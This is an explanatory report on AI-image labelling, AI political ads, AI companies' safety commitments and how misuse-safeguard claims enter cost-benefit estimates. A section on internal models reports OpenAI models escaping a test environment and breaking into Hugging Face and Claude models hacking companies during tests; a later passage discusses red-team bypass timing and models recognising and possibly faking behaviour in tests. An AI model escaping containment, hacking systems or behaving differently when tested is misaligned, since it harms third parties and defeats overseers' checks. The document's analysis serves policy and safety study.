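*Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports the lowest disclosure rate, from a Resemble AI study of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. Resemble AI sells detection software, so it gains from alarming results, and its detector may have flagged some genuine pictures. But even if half of the flagged files were false alarms and both files with disclosures were AI-made, the disclosed share would be only about 0.1%.

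### Political ads in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 midterms were the first American elections in which campaigns used AI-made video widely. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in 2024. By 11 October 2026 it had counted 220 ads and more than $137 million in spending (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). Only 27% carried any disclaimer (Jones Walker, *You Believe What You See, And This Election Is Built Around It*, 2026). The final count was nearly 300 ads and $187 million, and most still did not disclose their use of AI (UA.News, *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US*).

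The true share of undisclosed ads is probably higher. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the group finds ads through news reports, its own coders and searches for AI disclaimers. The searches favour ads that disclose their use of AI, and the count misses undisclosed ads that nobody recognises as AI-made.

The Wesleyan group counted disclaimers, which campaigns choose to put on the screen, so these figures measure how often campaigns tell viewers about AI when they could easily do so. They do not show that watermarks failed, because the group did not count signals hidden in files. An undisclosed ad might contain an intact watermark that no broadcaster or platform checked. It might also come from a tool that adds no mark, or have lost its mark when an editor combined several clips. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need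 the original files and every developer's detector.

State laws seem to have made little difference to whether AI-made campaign ads carry disclaimers. About 30 states regulate deepfakes in campaign ads, though NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) notes that some of them don't require disclaimers. Boston 25 News' *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, an Associated Press story, covers the 164 ads known by September. It reports that 29% of the ads in states with disclosure laws had a disclaimer, compared with 32% in states without. If the ads were split evenly between the two groups, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about seven points, so the three-point difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the ads also fell outside their state's law or ran before it took effect. The comparison gives no sign that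 the present laws work, but it is weak evidence about what a well-enforced law would do.

In an online experiment that Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University and his co-authors reported in 2024, people found candidates less trustworthy and less appealing when their ads carried AI disclaimers. This gives campaigns a reason to hide their use of AI and puts those that disclose it at a disadvantage. As many as 37% of the participants did not remember seeing a label.

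Viewers may also believe a video despite its label. Michael Lee, a Republican state senator in North Carolina, ran an AI-made video of his opponent, who owns a yoga studio, twisting into impossible positions. The video carried a disclaimer, yet Jones Walker reports that some of her supporters asked why she had agreed to be filmed. Disclaimers can also be vague. The Wesleyan researchers write in Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (2026) that campaigns used AI for everything from realistic deepfakes to subtle touch-ups, and that one Oklahoma candidate's disclaimer did not specify which. A viewer who reads "made with AI" cannot tell whether AI invented the speech or only the background.

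### Whether some labels are better than none

Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute Indicator's first audit. They said labelling was a work in progress and would improve. A Google spokesperson told the Post that Content Credentials were one part of the company's approach and that adoption would take time. The main objection to this reply is that incomplete labelling may not be a step forward, because viewers who get used to seeing labels on fakes may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is genuine.

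Psychologists first observed the implied-truth effect with fact-checking. When only some false stories carry a warning, people believe the unlabelled ones more. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises the original finding and adds that the effect persisted after researchers explained the labelling policy to participants.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested AI labels in a survey of 1,354 people, who judged news posts with pictures. The posts combined true and false claims with human-made and AI-made images, so the researchers could also measure how labelling some posts affected belief in the unlabelled ones. As intended, labels made people less likely to believe false claims with AI-made images. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI images.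 People were treating the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true, although it describes only the picture's origin. An AI image that has lost its label looks just like an unlabelled photograph, so it should also make false claims more believable.

Other results are mixed. *Deepfakes*, a student experiment at the London School of Economics, showed 163 people eight real videos and eight deepfakes, and put warnings on four deepfakes for one group. It found no implied-truth effect, and the warnings did not make people better at spotting fakes. With about 80 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.44 standard deviations, which is fairly large, so it cannot rule out a smaller one. The Debrief, a science news site, described an experiment with more than 400 people which found that an AI label could make false science posts seem more credible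 and correct ones less credible.

People can also believe an accurate label and still find the message just as persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The argument was about equally persuasive in all three groups. Labels may be more effective on fake photographs, because their effect depends on people thinking the event happened, whereas an argument can be sound whoever wrote it.

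Whether partial labelling reduces belief in fakes overall depends on how many it covers. Let *s* be the share of fakes with a label, *d* the average fall in belief when a fake has one, and *u* the average rise in belief when a fake lacks one. Labelling helps overall only if

*s* × *d* > (1 − *s*) × *u*.

Labels do more good than harm if the benefit per labelled fake (*d*) is more than about half the harm per unlabelled one (*u*) at the 67% labelling rate that LinkedIn and Pinterest reached in March. The benefit must be about twice the harm at the 33% rate in Indicator's first audit, and six times the harm at Instagram's 14%. The harm *u* may be smaller where labels are rare, because viewers have less reason to expect one. But people who want to deceive have the strongest motive to remove marks or choose tools without them, so the fakes that escape labelling are probably more harmful than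 average. The formula also leaves out the damage to true posts. The companies' reply is therefore plausible for the best platforms and doubtful for the worst, but nobody has measured *d* and *u* on a real platform.

### Labelling duties that are now law

Labelling has since become a legal duty in several places. The transparency rules in the EU's AI Act began to apply in 2026 (Satish M, 2026, *AI Labels Everywhere*). They require developers to add machine-readable marks to AI-made output, and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. But EU law does not directly oblige platforms to label every AI-made post, so viewers may see no label even when the developer has complied. A Californian law signed in October 2025 addresses this gap by requiring large platforms to make information about a file's AI origin "conspicuously available". China has issued rules for both AI providers and platforms,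 and India, South Korea and Vietnam have also adopted or prepared labelling rules.

The United States has no federal law requiring political ads to disclose their use of AI, and bills against deceptive AI videos of federal candidates have not made it out of committee. New York requires disclosure, but the Republican candidate for governor, Bruce Blakeman, ran an AI-made video of his opponent without mentioning AI. The state's Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August. Boston 25 News reports no ruling, and Babwah Brennen told reporters that it was not yet clear how such laws would be enforced.

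## Whether companies keep their safety promises

AI companies have made promises about their own conduct, such as looking for dangers before a release or holding back a model they cannot make safe. Anyone with an account can test a filter or a teen mode, but sending prompts to a chatbot cannot show whether a company has kept these promises. Researchers therefore mostly compare the promises with what the company has published since.

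### Promises made to governments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-made audio and images, publish reports on their models, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change. The commitments carried no penalties, and nobody was responsible for monitoring them.

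At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. Twelve companies published a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the nonprofit SaferAI that graded those frameworks, lists six other companies that had promised one but not produced it, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Both still lacked a full framework in mid-2026.

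### Thirty yes-or-no questions

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from their wording. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

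The two scorers agreed 75.6% of the time, about halfway between the roughly 50% expected by chance and perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from vague commitments, such as to "advance privacy" and "protect children", which don't specify how companies should do so. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

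OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic, which scored 80%, is equivalent to one indicator.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits the company scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 66.7%, and even if the other two companies with any points had matched them, the average would have been 20.8%. The next weakest area was rewards for reporting flaws, which averaged 34.4%, with eight companies scoring zero. Security concerns do little to excuse low scores in that area, because a reward works only if people know about it.

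The highest average score, 92.2%, was for watermarking and records of origin, but companies that make no audio or images got full marks automatically. The eight companies that make either averaged 83.9%. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for all the dangers the commitment lists.

Even a perfect score would not prove that the commitments changed what a company does. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to what the White House asked for.

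### Grading the frameworks

SaferAI measured how much the frameworks commit companies to do, scoring each one on 65 weighted criteria that cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Firm wording such as "we will" earned more than tentative wording such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

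SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores were unsurprising. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore exists because companies have not adopted what their rivals already promise.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared the top score for safeguards against misuse, at 40%. None of the twelve frameworks set a measurable target for these safeguards, such as a bypass rate below 1%, and none showed that the planned measures would be good enough. Only OpenAI and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, described a process for outside verification of these measures, and both left it optional. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

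A company can hardly miss a target it never set, so the study is most useful for identifying which promises an outsider could catch a company breaking. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third, a conflict of interest that the study discloses.

### The latest safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers companies' conduct more broadly. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale dangers from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, including test results, reported incidents and whistleblowing policies. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades were lowest for preparation for extreme risks from future systems, where no company got above a D+.

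| | White House study | SaferAI study | Safety index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Do public documents show that the company did what it promised? | How specific and complete are its written commitments? | How responsible are its practices overall? |
| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Method | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0 to 100% | 37 indicators, letter grades from seven experts |
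| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |

The index leaves more to judgment than the other two exercises. Reviewers chose their own weights within each area, and not all of them graded every area. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gap between Anthropic's score of 2.66 and OpenAI's 2.28 is larger than the disagreement among reviewers. Companies also earn credit on one of the 37 indicators for answering the institute's survey, and on another for endorsing a 2025 political demand to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

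Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets people download and modify its models, which leaves it little control over their safeguards. That is a fair objection to some of the indicators, but it does not explain the absence of the framework Mistral promised at Seoul.

### Disclosure is not performance

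A company that keeps a share *k* of its promises and publishes proof for a share *d* of the ones it keeps will score about *k* × *d* in a study like Wang and colleagues'. A company could therefore score 50% by keeping every promise and documenting half of them, or by keeping half and documenting all of those. Raising *d* usually takes much less work than raising *k*, since it requires only a writer and some approvals.

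Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish evidence, and a full description of how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them. But at least one company had published something for every indicator on weight security, so companies did not need to withhold everything. An auditor at one of the higher assurance levels described earlier could separate *k* from *d* by inspecting the unpublished records.

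Scores based on companies' documents can also be too high. SaferAI took each framework at face value, including xAI's, which contained a commitment to share evaluation results. xAI nevertheless released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. The Future of Life Institute likewise says it has to assume official reports are truthful.

None of these scores establishes that a particular safeguard works. A framework that promised "filters" would get the same marks whether the company used Anthropic's commercially unviable prototype or its 2026 successor. The safety index comes closest to measuring performance because one of its six areas includes safety benchmark results, but the institute calls those results a floor.

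Rankings also depend on which documents the raters consider. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework made more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, which also considered research and model reports, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that ranked first in SaferAI's study is no longer in force. Under that version, Anthropic would pause if it could not provide the safeguards that a model's level of danger required. Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

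Anthropic (2026) attributed the change partly to the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. The company had hoped that crossing one would persuade governments and competitors to act. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. Longer laboratory trials take so long that a stronger model is available before they finish. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to provide some of the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report which found that the highest standard of security for model weights is "currently not possible".

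The company also argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

Williams and Freund compared the two versions of the policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Anthropic did not lower any existing protection, and it still promises to keep its ASL-3 safeguards for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. But it turned stronger measures, such as security able to stop theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. It will adopt those measures if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

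The old promise was also weaker than it looked. A footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, wrote in a personal defence of it that the company had always been able to revise the policy, although people could easily get the impression that it could not. Williams and Freund agree about the footnote but fault Anthropic for not correcting that impression. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher and treats the change as a matter of trust, because the company had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

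Williams and Freund disliked the new version of Anthropic's policy at first and then warmed to it. They would rather a company admit its constraints than leave in place a promise it will not honour, and point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold. That is a good argument for candour, but it does little to make the next promise credible. Anthropic says that it met the ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost, but it then withdrew the commitments that it expected to be far more expensive. Its record shows that it keeps promises it can afford, but outsiders most need to know whether it will keep the expensive ones.

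In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a list of dated goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and a report on overall risk every three to six months. One goal was to build an internal red-teaming method that works at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Unlike most frameworks, this one set a goal specific enough that the company could clearly miss it, but Anthropic did the comparison itself.

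The company's public change log lists earlier revisions that also made the policy easier to keep. Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests in 2024 three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it widened the group of insiders that the security standard does not have to stop. More recently it has tightened some rules. In April 2026 it allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, to request outside reviews of the risk reports and required the Trust to approve the reviewers.

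Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier. A company can evidently behave more cautiously than its written policy requires. But because this pause was voluntary, the policy gives outsiders no basis for objecting if the company ends it early.

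### Google, xAI and changes with less explanation

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios inferred in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put anything durable in its place.

SaferAI compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework. The older one set a threshold at AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The newer one defines the threshold only as "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also replaces three named safety councils with an "appropriate governance function" and allows the company to justify a release on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond that of products competitors already offer.

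xAI's draft framework had specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking, and the final framework, published that August, no longer contained them. The draft thresholds may have been badly chosen. Neither company gave a clear justification for its changes, however, so an outsider cannot distinguish a correction from a retreat, whereas Anthropic's critics could at least argue with its reasons.

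Google's best-known dispute was about the timing of a model card. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model and published the model card only some weeks later. Google held that an experimental release did not yet require one. Critics thought the promise to report on significant new models applied as soon as the public could use them. The argument continued into September, when *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported that civil-society groups were worried Google DeepMind was failing its commitments through "a novel way to release new models".

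The critics have the stronger argument. If a company can postpone its report by choosing a different label, the promise has no deadline. A yes-or-no rubric would also miss the delay, since a late report earns the same point as a prompt one, although people need the information most when a model is new. Google DeepMind's own framework does not set a deadline either, because it does not commit the company to publishing test results at all.

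### Models that never leave the building

Most of these promises take effect when a company releases a model, but its staff may use the model for months before that. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told journalists in September that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

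Two sets of incidents support his view. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the models were doing. Anthropic said Claude models had hacked three companies during tests while running without the monitoring and filters that protect the public versions.

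Before-and-after testing requires switching off safeguards, so doing that does not in itself break a promise. The failure was that the test environment did not contain the models and nobody noticed in time. These incidents are also weaker evidence about everyday internal use, in which employees give a model ordinary work. Chan did not connect his warning to a specific case, but he had just written a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, so he is not a hostile outsider.

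After another escape in September, OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months. In November it published new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. These introduce safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. They also require a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. This requirement matches the July safety index's recommendation that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before it becomes widespread. The value of a safety case depends on who can reject it, however, and the same index urged OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling the company's safety advisers.

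Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on how the company monitors models used by its own staff and on models it has not released.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

Consumer-protection law can apply to a voluntary statement if it misleads customers. American regulators generally ask whether a claim or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their decision. "Parents will receive an alert" could meet this test, while "we take safety seriously" is probably too vague. A promise to pause development less clearly meets it, since few people choose a chatbot for that reason, and a company that sincerely changes its mind has not necessarily deceived anyone. Virginia's lawsuit over Grok is now testing how far consumer-protection law covers an announced safeguard.

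California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates the frameworks directly. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes its main duties. The strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and implement a framework, and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. They must also publish a report before deploying a new model. That requirement would settle a dispute like the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro, unless a company could claim that an experimental release is not a deployment. Developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

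The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about compliance, but private citizens cannot sue. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. Damage to a company's reputation may matter more than the penalty.

According to SaferAI's study, the fines also cover breaches of a company's own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a breach. The fines make voluntary promises binding, but they also give lawyers a reason to remove firm promises before publication. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, so departing from its better-known scaling policy would not automatically break the law.

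New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. The EU has stricter requirements for what a framework must contain. Its AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give regulators a framework that meets specified criteria, so a vague framework can fail even if the company follows it fully.

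Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said in February that it was too soon to judge the law (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)). He had left out third-party audits, which were part of an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, but he expected them to return. Two laws signed in September 2026 partly bring them back by requiring AI auditors to register and barring them from checking their own earlier work, though neither rule has taken effect yet (Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). Developers still do not have to hire an auditor, but an audit can reduce their liability if their AI causes harm. On 18 November, California published recommendations for stronger safety legislation, including continuing oversight of developers (Varona's *Newsom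 Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026)).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The value of these audits will depend on what the auditors may examine. Anthropic's old policy provided for a roughly annual outside review, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". On those terms, an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its safety policy even if the policy was ineffective.

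Three bills before Congress would rely less on companies' own rules. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up tests for advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get approval before releasing any advanced model.

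## How safeguard claims enter estimates of costs and benefits

Anyone who decides whether a product should be on the market has to weigh its benefits against the harm it may do. A safeguard claim enters that calculation as a number, the share of harmful attempts that the safeguard stops. For misuse, the simplest version of the calculation is

expected harm = *N* × *p* × *D* × (1 − *b*).

Here *N* is the number of serious attempts a year, *p* is the chance that the product's help turns an attempt into harm, *D* is the cost of each harm, and *b* is the share of attempts that the safeguards block. The result is the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

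### An example with invented numbers

Suppose people make 2,000 serious attempts a year to misuse a chatbot for sabotage. Each attempt has a 1 in 200 chance of succeeding with the chatbot's help, and each success costs $50 million. Without safeguards, about ten attempts would be expected to succeed each year, causing $500 million of harm. The expected harm falls to $25 million if safeguards block 95% of attempts, but only to $200 million if they block 60%.

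Safeguards also have costs. Say the developer spends $40 million a year on filters, testers and reviewers. If the chatbot receives 12 billion legitimate requests and wrongly refuses one in a thousand, and each refusal costs the user $5 on average, these refusals cost users $60 million. Monitoring means that software, and sometimes staff, read private conversations. Lost privacy has no market price, so the $20 million assigned to it below is even more arbitrary than the other figures. Assume also that the chatbot brings its users $300 million of benefits.

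| $ million a year | No safeguards | 60% blocked | 95% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Running the safeguards | 0 | −40 | −40 |
| Blocked legitimate use | 0 | −60 | −60 |
| Lost privacy | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Residual harm | −500 | −200 | −25 |
| Net result | −200 | −20 | +155 |

The safeguards are worth having at either block rate, because they cost $120 million and prevent at least $300 million of harm. But the chatbot itself does more good than harm only if the safeguards block more than 64% of attempts. If the developer claims 95% and nobody else has checked, concluding that the chatbot is worth having requires trusting the developer's figure.

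An outsider can account for doubt about the claim in the calculation. Someone who thought 95% and 60% equally likely would expect $112.5 million of residual harm and a net gain of $67.5 million. That might be good enough for a product whose harms are moderate and reversible. For a product that could help cause an epidemic, an average over good and bad outcomes is much less reassuring.

The block rate doesn't always determine the result. If the chance of success, *p*, were 1 in 2,000, unprotected harm would be only $50 million, and the safeguards would cost more than they could save. If it were 1 in 20, even a 95% block rate would leave $250 million of harm and a net loss. In both cases, checking *p* would be more useful than testing the filter again.

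Published figures also seldom measure *b*. A developer usually reports the share of requests that a filter stops, but attackers can try repeatedly. Under the independence assumption used earlier, an attacker who tries 20 times gets past a 95% filter about 64% of the time, which would leave about $320 million of harm. The attackers who get through may also be the most dangerous. Suppose that 100 skilled attackers account for five of the ten expected successes and the other 1,900 people for the rest. A safeguard that stopped all 1,900 and none of the skilled attackers would block 95% of attempts but prevent only half of the harm.

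### Where blocked attackers go

The example assumes that attackers give up when the chatbot refuses. Some will use a search engine or another company's model instead. Suppose an attempt has a 1 in 500 chance of success with a search engine and a 1 in 250 chance with a rival chatbot that has weak safeguards. If the original chatbot still blocks 95% of attempts, total harm depends heavily on what the blocked attackers do next.

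| What blocked attackers do | Total harm | Harm if the chatbot did not exist | Marginal risk of the protected chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | $25 million | 0 | $25 million |
| Use a search engine | $215 million | $200 million | $15 million |
| Use the rival chatbot | $405 million | $400 million | $5 million |

The protected chatbot's marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what other tools already allow, is lowest where total harm is highest. Its developer could therefore accurately report that it adds almost no risk even when attackers often succeed. The argument also becomes circular if every company uses it. If two equally capable chatbots both lack safeguards, withdrawing either one changes nothing, so each has a marginal risk of zero, although together they may be responsible for a great deal of harm.

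The case for paying for safeguards is also weaker when attackers can switch to other products. With the rival available, the original developer's safeguards prevent only $95 million of harm, less than their $120 million cost. If the rival then adds equally good safeguards at the same cost, they prevent a further $180 million, because most attackers now have to use a search engine instead. Together, the two sets of safeguards cost $240 million and prevent about $275 million of harm. A rule that binds both companies can therefore be worthwhile even when neither would gain much by acting alone.

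Such a rule can't protect a model whose weights are already public. The International AI Safety Report 2026 put the best downloadable models less than a year behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, safeguards on closed models give governments only months to prepare. The report also warns that small additions to risk can accumulate over successive releases. If ten releases each multiplied an attacker's chance of success by 1.1, the chance would end up 2.6 times as high, although no single release would look alarming.

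### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, several of whom worked at UK AISI, is the most developed attempt to turn tests of safeguards into an estimate of harm. Its safety case shows how the developer of a hypothetical chatbot could argue that the product keeps expected harm below a chosen threshold. UK AISI describes the method as the link between the technical performance of safeguards and overall estimates of risk.

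*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes an argument based on safeguards from an inability case, in which a developer argues that its model is too weak to help an attacker much. Once a model has abilities that would be dangerous without protection, the developer has to rely on its safeguards instead.

Clymer and colleagues begin with a red team. Experts on the threat write a set of requests that a real attacker would need to make, and the red-teamers try to get useful answers to them. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an unprotected model's answer, and records how long the red-teamers spent getting it. This produces a curve for each red-teamer relating time spent to requests fulfilled.

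Account bans would interrupt the main red team's work, so the developer tests them separately. The main team keeps its accounts, but the developer tells it when it would have lost one and adds time to its score. A second team measures how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past identity checks.

The developer then puts these times into what the paper calls an uplift model. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year (*a*), the damage from each success (*D*) and how long attackers are willing to keep trying. They also estimate a curve *p*(*t*), the chance that someone who spends time *t* on an attempt will succeed. The risk is

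*R* = *a* × *D* × (average of *p*(*t*) over the times that attackers spend).

The developer calculates this risk twice, once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the uplift. (The paper's formula for the world without the assistant contains the curve for the unprotected one, but its definitions make clear that this is a slip.)

Safeguards enter as delay. Let *Q* be the number of requests a person can usefully make per day, and *E*(*r*) the extra time needed to get *r* answers past the safeguards. If *p*₀ is the success curve with an unprotected assistant and *p*ₛ the curve with a protected one, then

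*p*ₛ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₀(*r*/*Q*).

In words, a user of the protected assistant reaches the same chance of success, but later.

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose that a novice needs 50 answers from an assistant and can use one every two days, so the project takes 100 days without safeguards. Anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success, and anyone who stops sooner has none. If 30% of attackers would persist for 100 days, the average chance of success is 3%. Now suppose that getting past safeguards adds two days per answer. The project then takes 200 days, and if only 5% of attackers would persist that long, the average chance falls to 0.5%, an 83% reduction in risk.

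If 15% of attackers would persist for 200 days, the same safeguards would cut the risk by only half. The red team's results are the same in both cases, and only the estimate of how patient attackers are differs. That estimate comes from surveying experts, who have few past attempts to study.

If a universal bypass took three days to find, the project would take 103 days instead of 200, and the safeguards would achieve very little. The developer therefore has to keep testing after release. In the plan that Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer pays outsiders for new bypasses, buys bypasses on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice, and restricts access if it can't fix a serious weakness within a month. In their simulation of a universal bypass suddenly appearing, the estimated risk takes three months to cross the threshold because attackers still have to do the rest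 of the work. A response within a month is therefore fast enough in that example. They acknowledge that the one-month limit is arbitrary, and the three-month figure depends on the settings they chose.

### What the safety case takes for granted

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and acknowledge that some are false. But they argue that a developer can choose each assumption so that it overstates the risk.

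| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds in under two weeks | A more capable model could shorten the project |
| The number of attempts is fixed and spread evenly over the year | Cheap help could attract more attackers |
| Attempts are independent | Attackers can share a bypass |
| The assistant changes the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes | It might also encourage someone to act |
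| Attackers make the same requests in the same order, despite the safeguards | They may ask only for what they can't find elsewhere |
| Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more | A better-organised group could use many more |

The second assumption matters because cheaper tools can change how many people try. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) cites an academic study in which generative AI cut the cost of phishing attacks by more than 95%. A company that estimated *N* from past crime would miss any resulting increase.

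The safety case also covers only novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The red team's results are therefore conservative, since professional testers should find bypasses faster than novices would. But the safety case leaves out the well-resourced attackers who Anthropic says could get significant help from an unprotected Mythos 5. A developer would need a separate argument for those attackers, based on tests by red-teamers with comparable skills and money.

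The paper's argument requires the model to behave in tests as it does with customers. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues supported this premise partly by saying that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. Models now recognise tests much more often, as described earlier, so a developer would need new evidence for the premise, especially if it relies on refusal training.

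The method works best for long projects that require many answers. Clymer and colleagues say it would be hard to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm, or where harm follows faster than a developer can respond. Both conditions applied when Grok produced images undressing people, since one request was enough and the result appeared at once.

The uplift model is described as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, though more useful than no model at all. That seems right, because the model gives critics specific numbers to dispute, though it doesn't make the estimate reliable. Critics can ask why the developer expects 5% of attackers to persist and not 15%, but they can ask little about a statement that the safeguards are robust.

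### Where the other numbers come from

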